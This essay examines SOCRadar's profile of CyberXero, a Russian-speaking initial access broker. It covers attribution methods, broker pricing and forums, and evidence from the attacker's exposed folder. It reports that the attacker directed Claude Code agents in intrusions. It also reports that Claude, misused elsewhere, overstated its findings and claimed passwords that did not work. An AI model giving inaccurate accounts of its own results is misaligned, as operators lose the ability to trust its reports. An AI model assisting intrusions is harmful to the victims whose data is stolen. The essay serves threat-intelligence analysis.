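# CyberXero: SOCRadar's profile of a Russian-speaking initial access broker

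## CyberXero and the report that named it

In October 2026, SOCRadar, a company that tracks computer criminals, described an attacker called CyberXero as a Russian-speaking, financially motivated initial access broker, active since at least July of that year. Initial access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) relays SOCRadar's findings at some length.

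By that account, the attacker runs two campaigns at once. The mass campaign uses automated attacks on online shops and sites built with WordPress, free software that runs a large share of the world's websites, to gain access and steal payment data. In the targeted campaign, the attacker works manually against selected Ukrainian energy, utility and other critical infrastructure organisations, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. SOCRadar confirmed that the attacker took more than 628,000 records about individuals from four Ukrainian organisations and broke into others in Poland, China and the Netherlands. It could see this much because the attacker had left a working folder open to the internet. The operation was still running when The Hacker News wrote about it.

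### What the description asserts

The description "Russian-speaking" doesn't establish CyberXero's nationality or location, because tens of millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, many of them in Ukraine.

"Financially motivated" means that the attacker wants money, rather than secrets for a government or damage for its own sake. Researchers usually have to infer this from what an intruder takes and does with it. A financially motivated broker who sells to whoever pays could still have an intelligence service as a customer.

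Calling CyberXero an initial access broker requires more evidence than the rest of the description, because a broker needs buyers. An attacker who breaks in and only keeps the stolen data or demands a ransom isn't acting as a broker. The earliest activity SOCRadar attributes to CyberXero dates from "at least July 2026", but the attacker may have started long before.

Security researchers use "threat actor" for both individuals and groups, so calling CyberXero "a broker" does not mean it is one person.

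This description does not identify a person, a country or a government. Nor does it claim a state nexus, which is a judged link between an attacker and a government, ranging from loose alignment to direct orders. Many readers will assume one anyway when they hear of a Russian speaker attacking Ukrainian energy companies in wartime. The industry's vocabulary adds to the confusion. In a report on a different exposed server, CloudSEK, another threat intelligence company, calls the owner, who also brokered access, both "Russian-speaking" and "Russia-nexus". The second term claims a tie to a country, which takes more evidence than identifying a language and is still vaguer than a tie to that country's government.

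### SOCRadar and its report

SOCRadar is a threat intelligence company, which means it tracks attackers and sells or publishes what it learns. According to its homepage, *Extended Threat Intelligence Platform*, it monitors criminal markets, forums and Telegram channels for customers' leaked passwords and data, keeps an up-to-date map of the systems each customer exposes to the internet, sends alerts about phishing and fake versions of a customer's brand, and assesses suppliers. It also offers AI agents that "autonomously hunt, analyze, and respond to threats".

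Free reports on attackers are both research and advertising for products like these. A criminal who uses AI to find neglected websites is a nearly ideal example of why a company might want its exposed systems mapped. That is no reason to think SOCRadar invented anything, and it does this sort of investigation routinely. *Chinese Cybercrime Infrastructure Detected* (30 April 2026), also from SOCRadar, describes another automated operation that scanned the internet for vulnerable web applications and ran its attacks as a series of structured missions. But the commercial interest is a reason to separate what SOCRadar found in the attacker's files, such as a stolen database or a log, from what it concluded about motive and trade, because a company has the most freedom in how it words its conclusions.

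The Hacker News wrote on Monday 12 October 2026 that SOCRadar's report had come out "last week", meaning between 5 and 11 October.

Other outlets covered the story on 12 and 13 October. *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) and *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft* (Jungco, 2026) give the same total. *Витік даних 628 тис. українців* (Пушкар, 2026) credits SOCRadar and adds a figure of 564,000 subscribers of Kharkiv's heating network. The public account of CyberXero rests on SOCRadar, so the four articles that share this total do not independently confirm it.

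The retellings also differ slightly. The Hacker News reports 628,000 records tied to individuals, while the Ukrainian headline describes a leak of data on 628,000 Ukrainians. The two are equivalent only if each customer has one record. According to Paganini's headline, the attacker used 51 AI agents to steal the records, but SOCRadar, as quoted by The Hacker News, calls the campaign against Ukrainian energy and critical infrastructure "curated" and "manual".

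### The terms of the case

SOCRadar's evidence came from an open directory, a folder on a web server that anyone can list and download without a password. Some web servers display a list of files when a browser requests a folder with no front page. Attackers who set up a quick server to move files between their own machines sometimes forget that strangers can see the list too. CyberXero's directory held a live working folder containing victims' data and logs of AI sessions.

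Attackers expose their own files by mistake surprisingly often. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server that someone had used to attack many victims with help from the same AI tool that CyberXero used. CloudSEK found a Chinese-speaking operator's entire home folder on the public internet.

An attacker targeting a WordPress site first seeks access to the administration panel, the password-protected pages where the owner edits the site, adds user accounts and installs extensions. Control of the panel gives the attacker control of the site. To keep access, the attacker may plant a web shell, a small program that lets them run commands on the web server later. The web shell remains even if the owner changes the passwords and fixes the flaw the attacker used, until someone finds the file and deletes it. This is useful to a broker, who may not sell the access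 until days or weeks after the break-in.

Exfiltration means copying data out of a victim's systems. The victim still has the data and may not notice the copying. The Hacker News reports "confirmed exfiltration" for four Ukrainian organisations, which is a stronger finding than a confirmed break-in because an intruder can hold access for months without copying anything.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that security teams use to simulate attacks on their own employer or a client. The operator uses a central computer, called the team server, to send commands to a small program on each compromised machine. Criminals use Cobalt Strike for real attacks, often with pirated copies. So many unrelated attackers use it that finding it on a server is little help in identifying who runs the server.

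SOCRadar found two setups that used AI agents. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in many steps with software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The attacker's workstation ran Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets its model Claude work on files and run commands. The attacker had divided the work there among 51 specialised agents. The Cobalt Strike team server ran PentAGI, an open-source agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system at its owner's request to find its weak spots.

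Several headlines have featured the figure of 51 agents. A Claude Code user creates an agent by writing down a role, some instructions and the tools it may use, and the same underlying model can fill every role. The agents are therefore something like job descriptions, and their number reflects how finely the attacker divided the work, not how large or capable the attack was.

### Why attackers have names, and often several

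Analysts name attackers they haven't identified mostly to keep their records organized. An analyst who investigates a break-in collects traces, such as server addresses, tools, reused passwords and file-naming habits. If the same traces turn up together in another break-in, the analyst files both under one heading, which needs a name that other people can search for. "The Russian-speaking broker with the open directory" would work in a single article, but it would be useless in a database with thousands of entries.

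When a company names a threat actor, it claims that certain incidents belong together. Attribution is a separate, reasoned judgement about who carried them out. It may identify only a language or a motive, or go as far as a person or a state. SOCRadar's description of CyberXero identifies a language, a motive and a trade, but no person or state.

Security companies follow no common rule for when to name an attacker. The DFIR Report named the operation it found "Bissa scanner" but calls the person behind it "the threat actor". CloudSEK introduces the Chinese-speaking operator by language and motive. SOCRadar's own April report has a description as its title. A company may name an attacker only because it expects to write about them again or wants the story to be easy to remember, so a name does not show that the company knows more about that attacker than about a nameless one.

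One attacker may end up with several names because each company starts its file from what it happens to see. For example, the hackers whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard are known to other companies as APT29 or Cozy Bear, and the American and British governments link them to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. According to InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026), the report used the label GTG-20006 for a group that had spied on Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers. One of the group's operators went by JackPoterz. Anthropic cautiously connected GTG-20006 with Midnight Blizzard. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that the company called its identification consistent with public reporting on Midnight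 Blizzard. If such a match turns out to be wrong, a company that kept its own label doesn't have to reorganize its file.

(GTG-20006 is not CyberXero. Anthropic's report came out about a month before SOCRadar's, and it describes espionage for a state.)

CyberXero could acquire more names in the same way. SOCRadar worked from the attacker's folder. Anthropic would see the accounts behind the Claude sessions, and CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, would see whatever traces the intruder left on the victims' machines. Each could give the attacker its own name, and some time might pass before anyone noticed that the names referred to the same attacker.

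The opposite mistake is to merge two attackers because their descriptions are similar. The access broker in CloudSEK's report speaks Russian, left a server exposed and began attacking Ukrainian targets late in the period CloudSEK examined. CyberXero also fits that description. The tools differ, since CloudSEK's broker used Sliver, a free counterpart to Cobalt Strike, but attackers often change tools, so this proves little. Many criminals speak Russian and sell access, so only a match in something less widely shared, such as a server, a password or an account, would show that the two companies had been watching the same person.

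SOCRadar probably coined the name "CyberXero". The Hacker News writes that the broker is "codenamed" CyberXero, the usual word for a label assigned by researchers. However, companies sometimes adopt a username they find in an attacker's files, and CyberXero could be one. The name's origin matters for checking the claim that the attacker is an initial access broker, because brokers advertise on criminal forums under names they choose themselves. Searching the forums for "CyberXero" is a sensible first step if the attacker uses that name, but if SOCRadar invented it, finding no such seller isn't evidence for or against the claim.

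## What an initial access broker is

An initial access broker breaks into an organization's network and sells the access, leaving the later crime to the buyer. Before selling, the broker checks that the access works and will keep working, and learns enough about the organization to describe the access and set a price.

The buyer is often a ransomware affiliate, a criminal who carries out extortion attacks with ransomware supplied by another group. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. According to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), buying access saves the affiliate work that usually takes weeks, and the affiliate can encrypt files within hours of buying a login. The broker usually earns much less than a successful extortionist but avoids the part of the crime that victims notice.

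In *Redefining Initial Access Brokers*, Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, classifies groups by whether they routinely hand access over to someone else, rather than by how far they go into a network. A group that does so still counts if it first spreads to other machines, gains more privileges or collects files, because all of that can make the access worth more. Talos prefers the wider term "initial access group" because brokers sell access, while some groups hand it over without a sale, such as an intelligence unit that passes access to a sister unit.

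A single break-in rarely shows whether the intruder is a broker, because brokers use the same techniques as other intruders. Talos finds it increasingly hard to tell the two apart from traces on a victim's machines.

### How a sale works

Most of what researchers know about the trade comes from criminal forums, where sellers advertise access. Flare's *Initial Access Broker Landscape in NATO Member States on Exploit Forum* lists the usual fields of an advertisement on Exploit, a long-running Russian-language forum. The seller gives the type of access, the victim's industry and revenue, the rights that come with the login, and some details of the network and its security software. The seller also sets an opening bid, the step by which bids rise, and a "blitz" price at which a buyer can end the auction at once. A made-up advertisement might offer remote desktop access, with ordinary user rights,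 to a German manufacturer with revenue of $40 million and 300 computers. Bidding would start at $1,000 and rise in steps of $200, with a blitz price of $2,500.

Brokers list a victim's revenue because it limits how large a ransom the victim could pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that brokers use revenue to justify their prices. They often copy the figure from commercial business directories, so it can be wrong. ZeroFox finds that access to victims in North America, Western Europe and Australia sells at a premium, and that government, healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure attract higher bids. Access that the victim is unlikely to discover also costs more.

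Sellers have to decide how much to reveal about a victim. If they give too little detail, nobody bids, but a full description lets a researcher identify and warn the victim, which makes the access worthless. ZeroFox nevertheless finds that sellers often include company names, email domains or network addresses.

Buyers and sellers have little reason to trust each other. A buyer who sees the password before paying can use it without paying, and a buyer who pays first may get nothing. *The Russian-Speaking Underground*, a Trend Micro study by Yarochkin, Kropotov and McArdle, describes how forums deal with this. Sellers build a reputation over months or years, and those without one may have to leave a deposit with the forum. The parties can also use escrow, in which a trusted third party, often the forum's staff, holds the buyer's money while the seller hands over the login or the address of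 a web shell. The third party releases the money once the buyer has confirmed that the access works. If the buyer and seller disagree, an arbitrator decides, and when the facts are unclear, members tend to side with whoever has the higher standing.

Most of these forums ban discussion of ransomware because it attracts police, but they still let brokers sell access. So a typical advertisement doesn't mention what the buyer might do with the access, and the broker may not know. The buyer may also wait before using it, and Talos finds that the delay varies a lot, depending on the buyer's schedule.

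A broker who sells regularly to the same ransomware affiliate doesn't need an auction, and perhaps doesn't need escrow either. ZeroFox counted about 370 listings of network access in the first quarter of 2026, down from 620 a year earlier, and thinks much of the trade moved to private channels after police closed several forums. The share of listings that mention an encrypted or private messenger rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, which is consistent with that explanation. But nobody can count private sales, and public listings would also fall if the trade were shrinking. ZeroFox suggests that some ransomware groups now do more of their own break-ins, which would reduce demand for brokers.

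Even forum sales happen largely in private. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP* examines a leaked database from RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum popular with ransomware groups, covering November 2021 to January 2024. One broker had posted 41 listings. The database held 1,899 private conversations but only 3,875 private messages, about two per conversation, so most people who made contact there probably bargained elsewhere. The lack of an advertisement is therefore fairly weak evidence that a suspect is not a broker. Chats with buyers, or payments from them, would be more useful to investigators.

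### What access costs

Reported average prices for access differ widely, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The security company Rapid7 reported in August 2025 that access cost just over $2,700 on average, with nearly 40% of offers between $500 and $1,000. That report covered three forums (Exploit, XSS and BreachForums) in the second half of 2024. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and puts the average at $113,275, about 40 times as much.

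Rapid7 takes this as a sign that brokers have become greedier and now go after larger organisations. But the two reports didn't cover the same forums.

Rapid7 had added two forums, DarkForums and RAMP, which supplied 429 of the 530 sale threads. DarkForums, where almost anyone can register, had by far the highest asking prices. The average asking price on RAMP was almost $6,400. The forums covered by both studies show no common trend. On Exploit, the average victim's revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million while prices rose sixfold. On BreachForums, revenue rose slightly while prices halved. XSS had too few threads to analyse.

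These are also asking prices, which are weak evidence of what buyers paid, and a few extreme ones can greatly distort an average. Flare's *Exploit Forum, Initial Access Brokers, and Cybercrime on the Dark Web* gives an average blitz price of $4,699 in data from 2023, which drops to $1,328 without the outliers.

ZeroFox breaks prices down by what the buyer gets, using some figures from other researchers. In this table, a VPN is the encrypted connection employees use to reach the company network from home. A domain is a group of centrally managed Windows computers, and its administrator controls all of them.

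| Access on offer | Typical price (US dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| VPN or other remote login with few rights | 100–2,000 |
| Login of an ordinary domain user | 500–5,000 |
| Administrator of a single computer | 1,000–10,000 |
| Domain administrator | about 8,200 on average |
| Large company or critical sector | 50,000 to more than 100,000 |

Unlike Rapid7, ZeroFox reports falling prices, with its average for lower-tier access dropping from about $1,427 in early 2023 to under $500 in the first quarter of 2026. An ordinary listing is probably priced between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and six-figure prices are best treated as exceptions.

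Initial access brokers most often sell ways into a company's internal network. Rapid7 found 29 kinds of access on offer in the second half of 2025. The most common were remote desktop logins (21.2%), which let someone operate a Windows computer remotely, and VPN logins (12.8%). When sellers stated what rights came with the access, they offered those of an ordinary domain user in 42.9% of cases and those of a domain administrator in 32.1%.

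Website administration logins and web shells are a different product. A small shop's website usually sits on a rented server at a hosting company, not connected to the owner's office computers, so a ransomware affiliate can do little with it. Other criminals can use it to copy card numbers at the checkout, send spam or host a fake bank page, but neglected sites are much alike, so the seller makes money on volume. ZeroFox names web shells and administration panels among the three main categories of access for sale, though its price list doesn't include them.

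The two products can overlap. A web shell on a server inside a company's own network can be a starting point for reaching the rest of that network, and an attacker who has broken into hundreds of sites can pick out the few that offer such a route. Some administration panels are also valuable in themselves. They were the most common type of access that Rapid7 saw on offer for government bodies, mainly on DarkForums.

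### Other criminals who break in the same way

A data thief sells copies of files, or threatens to publish them. The thief can sell the same database many times, even after losing access to the victim's network. VPN Central's *Leak Bazaar turns stolen corporate data into a more organized criminal marketplace* describes a service, launched in March 2026, that promises to remove useless material from stolen archives and make the rest searchable for buyers. In August 2025 Anthropic described an intruder who used Claude to analyse stolen data and work out extortion strategies. Large archives, cleaned-up databases, samples for buyers and threatening letters are all signs of this trade.

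Brokers tend to take passwords and leave other data. Talos' clearest example is ToyMaker, a group that has passed access to several ransomware gangs. In 2023 it broke into a critical infrastructure company. Cybersecurity Help's *ToyMaker* relays that the group spread through the network within a week and then stopped. Talos saw it take only credentials. Copying a lot of personal data is therefore some evidence that an intruder is not a broker, although a broker could also sell data.

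A card thief may break into the same online shop as a broker, through the same administration panel, but keeps the access rather than selling it, and uses it to collect card numbers for as long as customers enter them. Stingrai's *Dark Web Data Pricing 2026* (2026) puts the price of a single card with its security code at $10 to $40. A thief can also spend the cards directly. Yarochkin and colleagues describe services that ship phones and laptops bought on Amazon and eBay to Russia below the official price, often to turn stolen cards or shop accounts into cash. To identify a card thief, an investigator would look for code that copies details from a checkout page, files of card numbers, or delivery addresses for such goods.

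The evidence that identifies someone as a ransomware affiliate comes after the break-in: a copy of the encryptor (the program that locks the files), ransom notes, negotiations with victims, or a share of the payments.

State contractors are the hardest to separate from brokers, because both may hand access to somebody else. Talos suggests several signs of a state-sponsored group: it chooses targets that matter to its government, passes access on quietly to the same few recipients, and can wait a long time before doing so. ShroudedSnooper, a group that Talos and others link to Iran, handed over access to one victim more than a year after breaking in, whereas a broker generally wants to sell before the victim notices.

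None of these signs is decisive. A broker may hit a strategic target by chance, and the Center for Internet Security's *Initial Access Brokers* notes that brokers sell to states as well as to criminals. The same people can also work as both brokers and contractors. Talos gives the example of government contractors who sell access for extra income, and Cisco Talos' *State-Sponsored Threats* (2026) finds it likely that some Chinese state hackers have run operations for personal profit. Stronger evidence of a contractor would be a target list from a client, regular pay, or messages in which an official assigns work. Even an order for a particular victim isn't conclusive, since Talos thinks a state group could regularly buy access to chosen targets from a criminal who never learns the customer's identity.

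### The Aurora affiliate

A break-in alone can't establish whether an attacker is an initial access broker, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. CloudSEK (2026) found the open directory of a Russian-speaking attacker who had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July. At seventeen of them, the attacker had either domain-level control or a working session on a machine. The victims had no industry in common, and the attacker filed the results by organisation. So far, this evidence is consistent with the attacker being a broker.

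However, the directory also held the encryptor of a ransomware group called Aurora, with the group's ransom note inside it. Four of the victims later appeared on the website where Aurora names organisations it is extorting. CloudSEK used a key from the encryptor to read a finished negotiation between the attacker and a victim, and followed the resulting payment with the help of TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the attacker was an Aurora affiliate "operating directly, not a broker selling access onward".

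The conclusion seems right, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than the rest. CloudSEK points out that two weeks to about two months passed between the recorded access and the public listing, and argues that this is too short for a broker who holds access before selling it. But the timing fits both roles, because brokers usually try to sell quickly. CloudSEK's *Access for Sale* treats a gap of weeks as consistent with brokerage in the case of another Russian speaker.

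The payments are also weaker evidence than they look, because a broker could receive part of a ransom too. TRM Labs and CloudSEK saw ransom splits ranging from 21/79 to 46/54, which CloudSEK attributes to affiliates negotiating their cut for each victim. But Rapid7 finds that some sellers on RAMP offer access in return for a share of the proceeds. The encryptor and the negotiation are much stronger evidence, because a broker who leaves the extortion to the buyer needs neither.

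Some victims never appeared on Aurora's site. Some of these may have paid quietly, and the attacker may not have dealt with others yet. The attacker could also have sold access to a few of them, which would make the same person an affiliate in some cases and a broker in others. CloudSEK reports no advertisement, price list or conversation with a buyer that would suggest this.

The test for a broker is therefore whether the attacker sells access or is clearly preparing to sell it, not how many organisations they have broken into. A draft advertisement, a price next to a working login or a chat with a prospective buyer would each show preparation. A list of victims with their revenue is weaker evidence, because an extortionist needs the same figures to set a ransom. The "monetization infrastructure" that The Hacker News lists among CyberXero's machines would count only if it was meant for selling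 access, since card thieves and extortionists also need a way to collect money.

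## The evidence for who CyberXero is

SOCRadar found CyberXero through an open directory that exposed files from the attacker's own Linux workstation, according to The Hacker News. *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* (Дунаев, 2026) dates SOCRadar's report to 6 October and calls the discovery almost accidental.

Most finds of this kind are partly accidental, because they depend on which attackers were careless. Security companies systematically scan enormous numbers of servers and note any that return a list of files. Hunt.io does this routinely and saves a copy of each exposed folder in case the owner closes it. Hunt.io's *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026) describes two such folders and is a useful comparison for the CyberXero case.

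An attacker's working folder shows researchers things they almost never see on a victim's machines. But it doesn't include anything the attacker deleted, kept on another computer or arranged by phone. It may therefore be missing a broker's conversations with buyers, which could easily take place on a phone.

### What each kind of file can prove

The Hacker News lists AI session logs, scripts containing tokens, attack toolkits, reconnaissance output, agent configurations and stolen data.

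The session logs are probably the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. Claude Code keeps a timestamped transcript of each session on the user's machine, including the user's requests, the commands the agent ran and their results, so a researcher can follow an attack in order and read the attacker's exact instructions. The logs are weaker evidence that an attack succeeded. Дунаев reports that the model refused several harmful tasks, such as installing a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system), and a refused request proves only what the attacker intended. The model can also be wrong about its own results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude, when used by a Chinese state-sponsored group, often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The raw output of a command is therefore better evidence than the agent's summary of it.

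A token is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. Since a token normally belongs to one account, finding the same one on two machines is much stronger evidence of a link than finding the same tool on both. SOCRadar can't look up who opened the account and how they paid, but the service that issued the token can. Its records may show a false name or the victim of an earlier theft. Even so, the scripts with tokens may be the most useful files in the folder to the police.

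Toolkits show what an attacker was equipped to do, which may be more than they did. Like Cobalt Strike, they are weak evidence of identity. The access broker CloudSEK described, the Russian speaker who also attacked Ukrainian targets, mostly used unmodified public attack code, some of it still crediting its original authors. That broker's folder also contained Ingram, a free program for finding vulnerable cameras. Both servers that Hunt.io examined had Ingram too, but Hunt.io treats them as the work of separate operators.

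Reconnaissance output lists a target's machines, the software on them and possible weaknesses. It shows whom the attacker studied, but not whether they broke in. Дунаев reports that SOCRadar found reconnaissance of seven Ukrainian energy and utility companies but no confirmed break-in at any of them.

The agent configurations describe the jobs the attacker wanted done, but they don't show that an agent ever did them. The attacker may not have written the configurations either. Claude Code users share ready-made agents online, so a person can download dozens at once and change a few lines. If the configurations were the only Russian text in the folder, they would be poor evidence that its owner speaks Russian.

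Stolen data is the strongest evidence of harm in the folder, since the victim can compare it with the original. The data alone doesn't show who took it, because criminals resell and republish old databases. A session log that records the theft would supply most of the missing evidence. The data can also help to date the theft. Дунаев lists dated login records from the Kharkiv heating provider among the stolen files, and the attacker can't have copied those records before the date of the last entry.

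### The eight machines

SOCRadar used the folder to reconstruct eight connected "nodes", which are separate machines or services. The Hacker News describes most of them by function. Besides the workstation, they include a provisioning server that sets up other machines, which is useful when a hosting company shuts one down. A scanner looks for targets, and staging servers store malicious files for compromised machines to download. The "monetization infrastructure" could be anything from a shop for stolen cards to a payment account. The Cobalt Strike team server is probably also one of the eight.

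Researchers usually connect machines like these by following the addresses, keys and tokens in one machine's files to the next machine. This shows that the attacker used a machine, but not that the attacker owned it, because criminals rent staging servers and payment services from other criminals, who may have many customers.

The number of machines is also weak evidence of how many people are involved, because one person with a provisioning server could run all eight. The Hacker News describes a broker and Дунаев describes a group, and the infrastructure is consistent with either.

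### When the activity began

The Hacker News writes that CyberXero "is assessed to be active since at least July 2026" but doesn't name the file or record behind that date. The most obvious basis would be the oldest dated entry in the session logs or scan results, but this is an inference from the kinds of file in the folder.

Whatever the basis, the attacker's activity started no later than July. It could have started earlier, because the attacker may have deleted older files or moved to a new workstation that month. By comparison, the commands in the folder of CloudSEK's broker go back to mid-2025.

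The mass campaign uses a pair of WordPress flaws called wp2shell, which offer a rough check on when CyberXero started. The Hacker News reported in July that exploitation of these flaws was growing, so a July start would make CyberXero one of many attackers who took up wp2shell around that time. However, the flaws still work on any site whose owner hasn't installed the fix, so someone who first tried them in September would have left much the same traces. An attacker could also have been breaking into sites through older flaws long before wp2shell.

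File dates alone would be weak evidence, because copying or unpacking a file can reset its date and a computer's owner can set the clock to any time. Times in a session log are more reliable if they match a victim's records. The date an outsider first saw the folder is better still, because the attacker can't change it. Hunt.io gives such dates for its two servers, 30 May and 21 July 2026.

### How far the attribution goes

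Attribution is easier to judge as a ladder, where each higher rung usually takes more evidence.

| Rung | SOCRadar's claim about CyberXero | Evidence that would support such a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operation | Eight connected machines, two campaigns | Shared keys, tokens and working files |
| Language | Russian | Text the attacker typed for private use |
| Location | None | Connections from a home address, local payments |
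| Motive | Money | Sales, card theft, ransom demands |
| Person | None | An account, payment or mistake that leads to a name |
| Sponsor | None | Orders, pay, or a match with a group already tied to a state |

An analyst can link activity to an intelligence service without first identifying any individual hacker. For example, Anthropic's cautious match between GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard, which The Insider relayed, pointed directly to Russian intelligence.

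The claim that CyberXero is one operation looks well supported, because the folder contained both the mass campaign's scan results and data stolen from victims. Unrelated attackers are very unlikely to share a working folder, though colleagues might well do so.

The language claim is harder to check. The Hacker News calls the attacker Russian-speaking in a single sentence, without giving a confidence level or citing a file or other trace as evidence. CloudSEK, by contrast, says it has "high confidence" that its broker speaks Russian and lists its reasons. The missing detail matters because "Russian-speaking" could be based on weeks of typed instructions to an AI agent or on a few comments in a borrowed script.

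### Testing the language evidence

The best evidence of an attacker's language is text they typed quickly for their own use. Hunt.io recovered the operator's shell history, an ordered record of typed commands, which was almost entirely in Russian. The operator's other files also used Russian. Hunt.io concluded that the operator was "a likely native speaker".

CloudSEK has similar evidence, including keyboard slips in its broker's shell history that would be hard to fake convincingly. Russian speakers who work with computers constantly switch between Latin and Cyrillic keyboard layouts. They sometimes forget to switch back, so typing "ls", the command that lists files, produces "ды". Such slips could also distinguish a Russian layout from a Ukrainian one, where the same keys produce "ді". But many people in Ukraine also use the Russian layout, so a Russian slip wouldn't rule out a Ukrainian.

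Text meant for colleagues can be good evidence too. VMRay, a company that analyses malicious software, describes a private platform that several intruders used to coordinate their work. Its interface was mostly in Russian, and users were told to write in Russian. A gang has little reason to make its members write in a language they don't speak.

The language of a tool is a much less reliable clue to who is using it. ThreatRoundup's *A Crew Left Its Servers Open, Exposing Hospital and Law-Firm Targets* (2026) describes a Hunt.io investigation of a crew that used a toolkit written by a Russian speaker. Hunt.io judged the crew to be Chinese-speaking, so an analyst who looked only at the toolkit would have got the crew's language wrong.

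Even if the language is identified correctly, it doesn't show where the attacker is. Trend Micro's *The Ever-Evolving Threat of the Russian-Speaking Cybercriminal Underground* stresses that this underground operates across several territories. In Kyiv in July 2025, police arrested the suspected administrator of XSS, one of the main Russian-language forums. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2023) describes a "brain drain" of IT workers from Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which makes it harder still to infer a country from a language.

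Working hours don't settle the location either. CloudSEK reports that its broker was mostly active in the evening, Moscow time. But Minsk and Istanbul share Moscow's time all year, and Kyiv shares it during daylight saving time, so activity between July and early October would look much the same from any of these cities.

The address of a server is no better as evidence, since anyone can rent a server abroad. The first of Hunt.io's operators used a server in France from a Russia-based hosting company. The same operator kept a list of intermediary machines labelled "Kyiv-based egress", but at least one of them was in Russia.

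A more serious worry is that the attacker planted the Russian text. In 2017, researchers at the British company BAE Systems found Russian words in malicious software that they linked to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The words were there to mislead, which was clear from verb forms that no native speaker would have used. An attacker today could avoid such mistakes by using a language model. Claude, for example, can write comments and instructions in fluent Russian, so fluent Russian in a script is weaker evidence of a Russian-speaking author than it was a few years ago.

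The main reply is that private working files are harder to stage than public messages, which take almost no effort to post. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in December 2026 intruders replaced the homepage of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image and a link to the Telegram channel of Matryoshka 424, a pro-Russian group. Anyone who controlled the site could have posted that link. Criminals also use each other's names. *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes how rivals claimed to be ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data, after arrests had disrupted it. The security company Cyble separated the real group from the impostors partly by its cryptographic signing keys, which an impostor can't copy from a public post.

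To stage CyberXero's folder, someone would have had to keep up the pretence in everyday work over many sessions, hoping a researcher would find it. They would also have had to expose their own tokens, tools and stolen data while the operation was still running. That is a lot of effort and risk for a false trail that leads only to a language. Planting a few Russian files among genuine ones would be much easier, and an attacker who knew the folder was open could do it. The argument against staging is therefore strong if the Russian runs through the session logs, but weak if it appears only in a handful of scripts.

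SOCRadar is probably right that CyberXero speaks Russian. It had the session logs, which are the best place to look for evidence of language, and Russian speakers are common among initial access brokers. More certainty would require samples of the attacker's own typing.

### The rule against attacking former Soviet states

Russian-speaking criminals have long had a rule against attacking Russia and other former Soviet states. Forums ban members who sell access to victims there, and some malicious software checks a computer's language settings before doing anything else. DarkSide, the ransomware used in the 2021 attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States, would not run on computers set to Russian, Ukrainian or several other languages of the region.

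Hackers follow the rule mostly to stay out of prison. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and its police have usually shown little interest in hackers who rob only foreigners. According to SOCRadar's *China – Russia Cyber Crime Report* (2024), the conduct of the Chinese and Russian governments, which ranges from regulation to "tacit support", has helped cybercrime platforms thrive. The rule also prevented conflict among criminals from different former Soviet countries who worked together.

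Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended this arrangement for Ukraine. Conti, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, declared its support for the Russian government, and within days someone leaked years of its internal chats. Recorded Future found that such declarations, for and against the war, led to leaks and splits that damaged the "brotherhood" of Russian-speaking criminals. Another Recorded Future report (2023) lists shifts in targeting among the war's effects on cybercrime.

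Some of those shifts involved access brokers. In September 2022 Google's threat analysts described a broker that had supplied ransomware gangs before it began attacking Ukrainian organisations. Google believed some of the broker's members had belonged to Conti.

The rule still protects Russia but no longer reliably protects Ukraine. A criminal in Russia who robs a Ukrainian company has little to fear from the local police and might even win their approval, while a criminal in Ukraine who does the same in wartime takes a much bigger risk.

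Before 2022, an attack on a Ukrainian heating provider would have been a reason to doubt that an ordinary Russian-speaking criminal was responsible, and to suspect a state or someone outside the criminal scene. Today the same attack fits an ordinary criminal in Russia about as well as it fits a state hacker, so it is almost no evidence of whether CyberXero has a sponsor. It does make it less likely that CyberXero is based in Ukraine, although criminals sometimes rob their own countrymen.

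The mass campaign could provide a better test. An automated scanner attacks whatever its owner doesn't exclude, and WordPress is also common in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If CyberXero's target lists included Ukrainian sites but none from those countries, the attacker probably excluded those countries on purpose. This would suggest someone who still follows the rule except in Ukraine, and who may live where breaking it has consequences. The other three countries with confirmed victims (Poland, China and the Netherlands) don't help, because the rule never covered them.

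### Other exposed servers

Hunt.io's investigation, published in August 2026, shows how much a careful researcher will conclude from evidence that looks more incriminating than CyberXero's. The first of the two servers it examined held 120 files. The server's operator had taken over a Ukrainian online shop and used it as a relay for further attacks. The shell history recorded attempts to break into the websites of Ukrainian local councils, and some probing of a military site. The operator had also catalogued 58 compromised cameras in Ukraine, with scripts named after cities near the front. Another script sorted the users of a separate application by the type of drone they flew.

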